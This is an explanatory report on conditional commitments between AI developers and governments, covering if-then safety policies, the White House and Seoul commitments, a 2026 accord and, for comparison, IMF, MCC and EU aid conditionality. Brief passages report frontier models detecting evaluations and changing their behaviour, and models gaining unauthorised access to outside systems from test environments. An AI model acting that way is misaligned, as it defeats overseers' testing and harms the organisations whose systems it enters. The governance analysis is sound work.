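# Binding conditional commitments between AI developers and governments

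## What is a binding conditional commitment?

A binding conditional commitment is a promise that takes effect, or earns a benefit, only when a stated event or act occurs. It is binding because someone other than the promisor can impose a consequence if the promise is broken. Loan agreements and building permits contain many such promises, but they seem to be rare between AI companies and governments. Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have made governments many promises about testing and security, but in most cases the developer itself judges whether it has kept them.

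Development aid agreements have for decades used two methods to get parties to keep their promises. Conditionality makes a benefit, such as a loan instalment, depend on the other party's conduct. Under mutual accountability, both parties have stated duties and are reviewed against them.

Suppose an AI developer needs electricity for a new data centre, and a government wants to test the developer's next model before the public can use it. The developer promises the government's testers thirty days of access before release, and the government promises to connect the data centre to the grid.

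The United States once drafted something close to a binding conditional commitment. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Departments of Defense and Energy to look for federal land with ready access to high-voltage transmission and to lease it for frontier AI data centres. One lease term would have required the data centre's owner or operator to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. Such a memorandum states an intention to cooperate and usually has no legal force. This one would have covered joint research and evaluation of the models on the site, to assess national-security and other significant risks. The government offered a site and the chance to apply for federal permits, while the developer had to pay for its own power and transmission. The White House's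 *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* later revoked the order.

### Who can impose what

If the developer in the example shuts the testers out, what happens next depends mostly on the form of its promise.

| Form of the promise | Who can act on a breach | What they can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Customers, journalists, voters | Embarrassment and lost business |
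| MOU | The agency that signed it | Usually no more than an end to its own cooperation |
| Contract | The other party, through a court or arbitrator | Damages, termination, sometimes an order to perform |
| Licence condition | The regulator that issued the licence | A fine, or suspension or loss of the licence, subject to appeal |
| Statute | The regulator, prosecutor or court that the law names | Fines and orders, even against developers that never agreed to anything |

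The table is a rough guide because national laws differ and courts consider a document's terms as well as its title. A document titled "memorandum" can therefore contain enforceable clauses.

The commitments that the White House obtained in 2023 are declarations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts eight, made by 15 companies that said they intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force. Two cases from Rost (2026), *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, help illustrate the stronger forms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and it can issue recalls, require new labels and withdraw an authorisation. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but it cannot compel access, demand changes or stop a release, and a developer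 can end its cooperation at any time.

A commitment can have a strong legal form and still impose a weak duty. California's SB 53 is a statute, but as Rost points out, it requires developers to report incidents and gives nobody authority over deployment. The federal leases would have had a different weakness, because they relied on an MOU, which is a weaker legal form than a lease. A department could have enforced the clause that required a signature on the MOU, but it is much less clear whether anyone could have enforced the testing that the MOU described.

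A binding commitment can be voluntary. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which each developer may join a safety agreement or stay out, and those that join and then break their pledge face sanctions. In the model, this avoids the harm that blanket sanctions on risk-taking can do. The result is not evidence about real companies, but the model separates the choice to sign from the choice to comply.

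### Six parts

A complete conditional commitment has six parts, and most of the promises in this field lack at least two. In the small example they might look like this:

- Trigger: the event or measurement that brings a duty or a consequence into force. Here it is the developer's decision to release a model above an agreed level of capability.
- Duty: what the promisor must then do. The developer gives the testers thirty days with the model.
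- Verification: checking by someone other than the promisor. The testers confirm that the model they received is the one the developer later sells.
- Sanction: the loss for breach. The government may withhold part of the site's power.
- Counter-duty: what the other party owes in return. The government supplies the connection, at a stated capacity, by a stated date.
- Exit: the terms on which either party may leave or change the deal, such as six months' notice, with access still due for any model already in training.

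Performing the counter-duty can weaken the sanction. Once the government has energised the whole connection, cutting it off is slow and costly, and the developer knows that. A careful drafter would have the government release the power in instalments (called "tranches" in aid agreements), so that it always has something left to withhold.

Working versions of these parts exist in other fields. The FDA lets a manufacturer agree in advance on a range of acceptable changes to an AI device, and changes outside that range require a new review. Rost considers this the most transferable mechanism in the arrangements he compares. Nuclear safeguards include a counter-duty, since states accept inspection in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has a permissive exit clause, which lets a party leave on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003.

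### If-then commitments and exchanges

The best-known conditional promise in AI is the if-then commitment, which has a different structure. A developer promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on major companies to make such promises quickly, in detail and under independent scrutiny, to cover the period until regulation was complete. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea with the evaluation non-profit METR, set out the standard account in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

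His worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests a chance above 10 percent for a novice with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Nobody can run the real experiment, so testers use easier tasks as proxies, and the developer leaves a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

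The Carnegie Endowment primer covers the trigger and the duty thoroughly. It relies on outside auditors for verification and suggests an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if a rival outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. It leaves the sanction to future regulation, and Karnofsky expected voluntary promises alone to fail when large commercial opportunities were at stake. The primer gives the state no duties to the developer in return.

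The missing counter-duty changes the incentives. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unconditional commitments from those that depend on events or on the acts of others, and notes that a conditional commitment can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma where an unconditional one cannot. In the small example, suppose that keeping a promise lowers its maker's payoff by 1 and raises the other side's by 3. Each side then gets 2 if both keep their promises and 0 if neither does. If the developer commits to give access whatever happens, the government gets 3 by withholding the connection and 2 by supplying it, so it does better to withhold it. If the developer commits to give access only in return for the connection, the government gets 0 by withholding it and 2 by supplying it, so it connects the site. This works only if each side can see what the other has done. An if-then commitment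 is conditional on a fact about a model, so it gives the government no such reason to act.

The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first published policy of this type, shows what happens when the promisor controls most parts of the commitment. In version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) separated the safeguards it will pursue regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and described its new safety goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic and a leading author of the change, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old version had distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, a large sacrifice with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the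 relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

Critics who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a promise its maker can rewrite at any time was never a commitment. By the definition used here, they are right that the policy was not binding, because Anthropic always kept the power to revise it and had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July. The policy could still have had an effect. Karnofsky credits it with a level of resistance to misuse that the company would not otherwise have reached, a specific claim, though it comes from an insider. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not follow, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

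An exchange with the government would not remove the pressure that Karnofsky describes. If the grid connection depended on a test result, the developer would have one more reason to want a low score, so someone else has to determine whether the trigger has been met.

### Two asymmetries

Information asymmetry and capability asymmetry are separate difficulties. Information asymmetry means that one party knows facts about its conduct or product that the other cannot observe. For example, the developer knows how its model scored on internal tests and whether it is holding back a stronger one, but the government does not. Disclosure, audits and inspection can in principle close this gap. Capability asymmetry means that one party can do, test or understand things that the other cannot, even with the same facts. A ministry that received every training log might still be unable to work out what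 the model can do.

Rost ranked six governance arrangements by the gap in capability between the AI system and its human overseers. He rated each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six requirements from political theory, including accountability, outside power to correct or halt the system, and the ability of affected people to contest decisions. COMPAS, a statistical tool that US courts use in sentencing, is at the low end of the ranking. It predicts reoffending little better than untrained volunteers do. Its workings are a trade secret, but any trained reviewer could assess it if disclosure were forced. Frontier models, at the high end, can detect evaluations with nearly 80 percent accuracy and change their behaviour, so full access to them does not establish how they will behave in use.

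Out of six ratings each, sentencing tools had three that were strained or failing, the FDA had one, the EU's AI Act three, the UK institute four and developers' voluntary commitments six. Rost left the sixth case, nuclear safeguards, out of this count because it serves only as an analogy. The count rises unevenly across these cases, and hardly at all without the voluntary commitments. Rost was the only rater, and he acknowledges that the arrangements for the most capable systems are also the youngest and legally weakest, so six cases cannot separate the effect of capability from that of youth and legal weakness. His most useful finding for the design of commitments, which rests on plausible reasoning more than measurement, is that capability asymmetry should damage verification more than sanctions, because a regulator can order a system off the market without understanding its architecture.

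Rost's gradient also runs between a machine and its overseers, whereas a commitment runs between a company and a state, and the two gaps can differ. The UK institute has enough skill to publish serious evaluations, and Rost rates its accountability as adequate. Its one failing mark is for the power to correct or halt a system, which a legislature could grant at any time. In other cases the company does not know either. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which rules out a strong claim that the risk is low but does not prove that it is high. It also reports that longer laboratory studies finish only after more powerful models have appeared. A government that obtained everything Anthropic knows about that threshold would be just as uncertain.

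### How far the aid comparison holds

In aid, the roles are fairly stable. The donor holds the money and the recipient knows its own conduct. EBA (2023), the Swedish government's expert group for aid studies, observes that official aid always comes with conditions and that donors decide whether to give it. The roles can still overlap, since Chatham House notes that the EU has both provided and received aid in recent years.

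The roles of donor and recipient overlap much more between a state and a frontier developer. Like a donor, the state has things the developer wants, chiefly permission to build and sell, and its own business as a customer. It can also coerce a developer within its territory through legislation, which a donor cannot do to a sovereign borrower. Like a recipient, the developer knows its own conduct, but it also has technology the state wants to use and much of the expertise needed to judge that technology. The leases under Executive Order 14141 would have made the state a developer's landlord, examiner and customer. They would have imposed conditions on developers and required them to offer the government their models for national-security work, on terms at least as good as market rates.

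Some of the differences favour the state and others the developer. A finance ministry that misses a condition cannot usually take away something the donor depends on, whereas a developer can withdraw test access or refuse to sell. A state's testers may also be unable to read a model the way a donor's economists can read a budget. The balance also depends on the country, because a home state, where the developer is based, can grant and threaten far more than a host state, where the developer only sells, builds or operates.

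No published proposal appears to apply the clauses of aid agreements to AI developers, so the comparison between the two fields is an inference. Among related proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, which is an international agreement, not an exchange between a state and a company. Although UNCTAD is a UN body that works on development, its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) models industry commitments on corporate reporting of environmental and social performance, with certification that could later become mandatory. As summarised in the You On AI Field Guide's *Conditionality (Mazzucato)*, the economist Mariana Mazzucato wants governments to attach requirements such as data sharing and fair pricing to public support for AI companies, but this places no matching duty on the state. The AI Now Institute comes closest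 to mutual accountability by proposing that local governments which buy AI attach conditions that bind their own agencies as well as the vendors.

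## Have AI developers kept their promises to governments?

AI developers have kept some of their promises to governments, but there is too little public evidence to judge many others. The main promises are the commitments that the White House obtained from July 2023 onwards, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. None of the three sets a penalty for breaking it. A company that did so would mostly risk bad publicity, although it might be liable under consumer law if it had misled the public about its practices.

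| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 in July, 15 by September, 16 with Apple in 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | 6 |
| Promise made to | The US government | The British and South Korean governments, as summit hosts | The US president, who also signed |
| Main promise | Test, secure and report on new models | Publish a safety framework and hold back models that remain too dangerous | Four layers of controls and audits |
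| Condition | A model more powerful than a stated benchmark | A risk threshold that the company sets | None beyond training and deploying frontier models |
| Outside check on compliance | None | None required | An auditor that the company hires |
| Sanction | None | None | None |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous capabilities, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased model weights. They also promised to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can do, research risks to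 society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The first round of promises, in July, covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else then on the market, so it did not apply to a company's next model if that model still trailed the leaders. When a second group of companies joined in September, the White House extended the promises to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the White House never created a way to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done. President Trump later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but the companies' commitments stayed in place.

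That study also scored the companies. Its four researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and applied them to all 16 companies. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 cases and agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. They excluded press reports and leaks, and gave a company a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

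The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80.0, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent and the September group 44.6 percent. Apple, which had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, scored 13.3 percent. Both 2023 groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group scored higher because its business was closer to what the White House had asked for. Some of the later signatories barely develop models, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applies to them.

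Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and the top three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) scored 66.7 percent. The study's abstract gives an average of 17 percent, which fits the individual scores. Its main text gives 22.9 percent, which cannot be right because eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7 percent allow an average of at most 20.8 percent.

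Companies did worse on some individual indicators. None met the one on helping citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic met the one on sharing non-public information with the government. Both had signed MOUs that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for risk assessment. Because the promises were made to a government, the result on information sharing is perhaps the most telling in the study, though it too depends on what the companies had made public.

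The commitment on identifying AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92.2 percent, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and received those points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9 percent, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might, for example, protect its model weights well and sensibly keep the details private. The scoring could also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even where a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-safety organisations,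 although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study also could not show what the promises changed. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but a company with a product to sell would probably do that anyway. The 53 percent average is therefore best read as a rough lower bound on how much of the promised conduct took place, whether or not the promises caused it. An earlier check by *MIT Technology Review*, which the study cites, had a similar result with a different method. A year after the first signings, its reporter asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. The companies had made progress on testing and watermarking, but there was less evidence of information sharing and public reporting.

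### Seoul and the promise to hold back

The Seoul commitments were closer to the if-then form. Each signatory promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a framework for managing severe risks. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain what it planned to do as a model approached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

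As written, this is the most demanding of the three promises, because it covers development as well as release. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model has reached them. The companies also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess the risks.

The duty to publish a framework is easy to check. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline, so several of the 20 signatories appear to have missed it. The duty to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because a company has to act only if it finds that a model has crossed a threshold.

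### How Anthropic changed its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy predates the Seoul commitments and is the sort of framework they called for. In the first version, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if it could not keep up with the safeguards they required. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer commits to pausing. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

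Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It added that no company could reach the highest level of security without government help, and that governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. The pressure on test results that Karnofsky described was another reason.

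These are serious reasons, but most of them were foreseeable in 2023. A pause would clearly be expensive, and a pledge to pause was valuable only if Anthropic would otherwise have preferred to continue. The critics' objection to promises that their maker can rewrite applies here, because Anthropic could withdraw the pledge without breaking it.

The new condition is also harder to verify. An auditor can, at least in principle, repeat a capability test, but a "significant lead" depends on what rivals have built in private, and Anthropic itself makes the estimate. The change also seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which has no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind. But each signatory sets its own thresholds and can change them, so a government would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken the promise.

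### The Accord of September 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The administration had already met the leading companies in August to discuss the treatment of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the government did not publish its rules, whereas the Accord is public and one page long.

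It describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
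4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The wording leaves some doubt about how much the companies promised. In the passages quoted by Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the signatories begin with an opinion: "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They then list the four layers as bare verbs (implement, empower, partner, designate), without dates. Towards the end they say they believe the controls and audits are critical, and only then make something like a promise: "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

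Press accounts restated those bare verbs as duties of different strengths. Infosecurity Magazine used "should" for some of the layers, The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) used "will", and Republic World used "must". The passages they quote from the Accord contain none of these words. A fair reading is that the companies made one general commitment to build all four layers, without saying when or to what standard.

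The Accord goes further than the 2023 text in one respect. Its signatories commit themselves whether or not the law requires it, whereas the 2023 promises were to last only until regulation replaced them. The signatories also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The Accord's gaps are mostly in verification and penalties. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, no federal agency supervises compliance and there are no penalties. The Accord also sets no qualifications or independence rules for auditors, specifies no testing methods and does not require the results to be published. A company can choose and pay its own auditor, and the board committee has no set duty when the auditor finds a serious problem. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

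His signature is also on the document, but none of the four layers requires the government to do anything. The companies may have received something unwritten in return. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. If there was such an exchange, the companies cannot enforce what they were promised either, because a later president or Congress could still regulate them.

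### The December deadlines

Deadlines for implementing the Accord were set two months later. The White House's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), met representatives of the six companies on 3 December 2026. CNA (2026) published the main points of the White House's statement, and *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (Folha de Pernambuco 2026) added some details.

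| Milestone | Deadline | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Announce a roadmap and timetable for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed" |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim to" |

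Three of the four milestones are therefore commitments. The last, which is the only one that would produce a judgement on whether a company had complied, is an aim. A company that missed it could truthfully say it had tried. Even a company that achieved it would have no duty to publish the committee's findings, because the milestone calls only for the committee to meet.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. An auditor could spend that month learning how the company works, but the company would be writing the standard with its auditor already under contract. The signatories acknowledged that they need standards for audits and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. For now, the companies control the standards,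 the choice of auditor and the publication of results.

The meeting did strengthen the Accord somewhat. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that it "adds heft" to an agreement that Semafor still calls nonbinding. Deadlines at least let outsiders tell when a company is late, which was impossible for most of the 2023 commitments. The task force could also call the companies back and ask what they had done. As of 4 December 2026, none of the deadlines had arrived, and reports of the meeting did not name any company's auditor.

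### Do voluntary promises spread good practice?

Defenders of voluntary promises argue that these promises turn one company's practice into an industry norm, which a legislature can later make compulsory. For example, Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, other developers wrote their own, the Seoul signatories promised to have one, and California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it. The legislature would probably have taken longer if it had had nothing to copy.

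The National Law Review makes a similar argument for the Accord. Banking and other regulated industries already use internal controls, independent testing and board oversight, and a law that required them might stay useful longer than one that prescribed technical safeguards for a fast-changing product. Congress could keep the four layers and add the missing rules on auditors and reporting. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, welcomed the leading American developers' commitment to several layers of audit and said it should give people more confidence in the technology.

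The compliance study offers some support for this defence. The six companies that were members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time of scoring averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other ten. The Forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help its members meet voluntary commitments. Companies did best on the commitment to label content, and six of the eight that made audio or image models sat on the steering committee of a shared labelling standard.

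Neither comparison shows that the promises caused the good practice. The Forum's members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write safety documents and more reason to expect scrutiny, so they might have scored well without joining. The pattern across commitments suggests a narrower benefit. Companies did well where the promised act cost little or helped sell the product, and badly where it was expensive or let outsiders see their operations. Anthropic's pause pledge, which would have cost more than any other commitment discussed here, lasted less than two and a half years.

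Voluntary promises also apply only to the companies that make them. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the executives who attended the White House meeting without signing. Microsoft had signed the 2023 commitments and had the fourth-highest score in the compliance study. It has no commitments to the government under the Accord and no December deadlines to meet, though this does not mean that its safeguards are worse.

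A voluntary promise may also delay the law it is supposed to prepare for. A government that can point to a signed document has less reason to legislate, and the vice president's remarks suggest that the administration saw the Accord partly as an alternative to regulation. Whether the delay does harm depends on how much the companies would do without a law, which existing evidence cannot establish.

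A modest reporting duty would help answer that question. The compliance study recommends that, six months after signing, companies publish what they did under each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. For the Accord, that would mean a report by the end of March 2027, but no signatory appears to have promised one.

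## How do conditions and mutual accountability work in development aid?

Aid agencies attach consequences to promises mainly by dividing aid into instalments and deciding at set points whether to release the next one. The White House Accord has no comparable mechanism. Aid procedures differ mainly in who decides and in what the recipient can do if the money does not come.

Conditions also differ in timing. A country must meet an ex ante condition, such as a minimum score for control of corruption, before an agreement starts. An ex post condition applies once the agreement is running, and the donor checks that it has been met before paying more. (Some writers on aid instead call any promise of future reform ex ante, because the government makes it before it gets the money.) An ex ante condition lets the donor judge a government by what it has already done, but the condition alone gives the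 donor no influence over what the government does after signing. With an ex post condition, the donor keeps that influence for as long as there is money left to pay.

### An IMF programme

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to member countries that are running short of foreign currency for imports and debts. The borrowing government sets out its planned policies in a letter of intent, with help from IMF staff. The loan then follows the steps in the IMF's *Guidelines on Conditionality*, which date from 2002 and still apply:

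1. The government takes any prior actions. These are measures that the IMF wants in place before its Executive Board approves the loan or completes a later review.
2. The Board approves an arrangement, which assures the country of money up to a stated amount over a stated period, on stated terms.
3. The IMF pays in tranches. For each one, the government normally has to meet a set of performance criteria by a particular date.
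4. The Board reviews the programme, usually every six months, and completes the review only if it believes that the programme is still on track.
5. A government that has missed a criterion needs a waiver from the Board before it can draw the money.

A performance criterion has to be specific enough for IMF staff to monitor objectively and important enough that a breach should interrupt payments. It should also be within the government's control. The IMF lists a ceiling on government borrowing from the central bank as one example. A target for economic growth would be a poor choice because a drought could cause a government to miss it.

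The IMF also sets softer conditions. Structural benchmarks are reforms that are hard to measure, or that matter too little to stop a payment on their own. Indicative targets are numbers that the IMF tracks while the outlook is too uncertain to set a firm criterion. A government that misses a benchmark or target doesn't need a waiver, but the Board considers the failure at the next review.

The Board can waive a breach if it expects the programme to succeed anyway, either because the breach was small or temporary or because the government has corrected it. It can also waive a criterion when the data have not arrived, unless there is clear evidence that the government will miss it. These waivers make the sanction less automatic. Some flexibility is sensible because a rigid rule could cut off a country in crisis over a trivial breach, but borrowers may come to expect waivers.

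The guidelines also allow floating tranches, which the IMF pays when a government completes a reform rather than on a fixed date. An agreement with an AI developer might need something similar, because nobody knows when a model will reach a given capability.

An IMF arrangement is not an international agreement, and the IMF avoids contractual language in its documents. The borrower's promises are still binding in the sense used here, because the IMF can withhold money. The IMF's commitment to the borrower is weaker, because its Board can use its judgement at each review even if the borrower has met every criterion. The IMF's assurance is a Board decision rather than a contract, so a government that disagrees with the Board cannot sue for breach of contract.

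### Ghana's final review

Ghana's most recent loan went through all of these steps. The Board approved about $3 billion in May 2023, after a debt crisis the year before, and completed the sixth and final review on 27 July 2026. According to the IMF's *Ghana 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026), Ghana had met all but one of the performance criteria for the end of December 2025. The exception was a ceiling on the central bank's claims on the government. The central bank had been buying gold under a state programme, and an agreement to share the costs left the government owing it 5 billion cedis. This pushed the bank's claims over the ceiling by 3 billion cedis, or 0.2 percent of GDP.

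Ghana asked for a waiver. As a prior action, it signed an agreement to move the gold purchases from the central bank to GoldBod, the state's gold board. It also promised to rebuild the central bank's capital. The Board granted the waiver because the breach was temporary and Ghana had taken corrective action. It then released the last $371 million, about 12 percent of the loan. The payment came almost seven months after the test date.

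The IMF also made one of its conditions stricter during this review. Ghana was due to start using the first stage of a new tax administration system by the end of March 2026. This was a structural benchmark, so missing it did not by itself stop the money. When Ghana missed the date, the IMF made the reform a prior action, and Ghana finished it in June. Of the other seven benchmarks, Ghana met three on time and three late, and had not met the last when IMF staff finished their report.

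Ghana has committed to recapitalise its central bank by 2032, but the IMF has made its final payment and has no tranche left to withhold if Ghana does not follow through. Ghana asked for a 36-month Policy Coordination Instrument, under which the IMF reviews a country's policies without lending to it. A bad review could still deter donors and investors, but the reviews would end about three years before the recapitalisation is due.

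### A Millennium Challenge Corporation compact

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government agency, gives large grants to poor countries that it considers well governed. Between 2004 and 2019 it signed 37 grant agreements, called compacts, with 29 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Millennium Challenge Corporation*. MCC puts more weight than the IMF does on ex ante conditions, which countries must meet before they receive money.

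The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) starts by publishing the indicators it will use to select countries. The indicators, most of which come from outside bodies, cover how justly a government rules, how much it invests in its people and how free its economy is. A country has normally had to beat the median for its income group on at least half of the indicators and pass a separate test on corruption. MCC's board then chooses among the countries that qualify, so passing does not guarantee a grant. The chosen country negotiates a compact, which sets out the projects, the money and the conditions for each payment. The US statute published by GovInfo requires MCC to put the full text on its website within ten days of entering into the compact, so outsiders can see what each party promised.

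MCC's *Policy on Suspension and Termination* (2013) gives three grounds for stopping the money:

- The US government has formally determined that the country's activities are contrary to American national security interests.
- The country has shown a pattern of actions inconsistent with the eligibility criteria.
- The country has failed to meet its responsibilities under the compact, for example by missing a key condition for payment.

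The eligibility ground turns an ex ante condition into a continuing one. MCC can act on conduct that could reasonably be expected to lower a country's scores, without waiting for them to fall. The national security ground is much less predictable for the recipient, because the president or secretary of state makes the determination and can do so even if the country has kept every promise in the compact.

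MCC can respond in stages. Its managers can withhold a single payment when a country has not met the conditions for it, and under MCC's policy, this is neither suspension nor termination. The chief executive can also send a formal warning to the country's head of state or government, after consulting the board. The board decides whether to suspend or terminate all or part of the grant, after a recommendation from the chief executive. MCC must then give the country its reasons in writing and, if it has suspended funding, list any steps required to restore it. It must also consider the effect on the intended beneficiaries and report to Congress.

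In 2009 MCC terminated a four-year, $110 million compact with Madagascar, citing an undemocratic change of government, Devex reported. The country's new rulers had broken with the standards under which it had qualified, regardless of how the individual projects were going.

MCC has looser rules for closing a programme after a sanction. USAID OIG (2025), the inspector general's office that audits MCC, found that the agency's closure policy applies to suspended and terminated programmes only "to the greatest extent possible". The policy does not require MCC to follow a specific process for closing them, or to record why it skipped a step. The auditors warned that this could expose money already spent to fraud and waste.

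Compacts can also end without any breach. The standard clauses in Law Insider's *Common use of Termination; Suspension Clause in Contracts* let either party terminate without cause. They also let MCC charge interest, from the date of the violation, on money it reclaims. Both sides have the same right to leave, but a government that loses its funder halfway through building a road is worse off than a funder that loses a project. MCC has recently cut several of its country programmes, but it appears to have survived in a smaller form. According to Devex, MCC's final list of cuts was shorter than the one it first proposed, and the agency planned to award $287.3 million in contracts in 2026.

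### The EU's essential elements clause

The Cotonou Agreement between the EU and the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) states, signed in June 2000, attached conditions to trade and political cooperation as well as aid. It made respect for human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law "essential elements", as ECDPM's *Recent Cases of Article 96 Consultations* explains. A breach of any of these could justify suspending the agreement. The *Cotonou Agreement* (2000) applied the same standards to the ACP states and to the EU and its members, and either side could start the enforcement procedure.

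The Council of the EU's *Article 96* sets out that procedure. A party that believed the other had breached an essential element first had to try political dialogue. If this failed, it sent its evidence to the other party and to their joint Council of Ministers, and invited the other party to formal consultations. The consultations had to start within 30 days and could last no more than 120. They focused on what the accused party had done, or would do, to remedy the situation.

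If the consultations failed, or the accused party refused to take part, the complaining party could take "appropriate measures". These had to comply with international law, be proportional to the violation and disrupt the agreement as little as possible. Suspension was a last resort. The party that imposed the measures had to lift them as soon as the reasons for them no longer applied.

The *Cotonou Agreement* provided two ways to move faster. A party could go straight to consultations if the other had persistently broken promises from earlier talks or had not talked in good faith. After an exceptionally serious and flagrant violation, a party could impose measures at once, and the accused party could ask for consultations afterwards. In less urgent cases, the EU usually began with public declarations, according to *Nonexecution Clause in the Relationship Between the European Union*, which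 traces the procedure back to an earlier treaty, the Lomé Convention.

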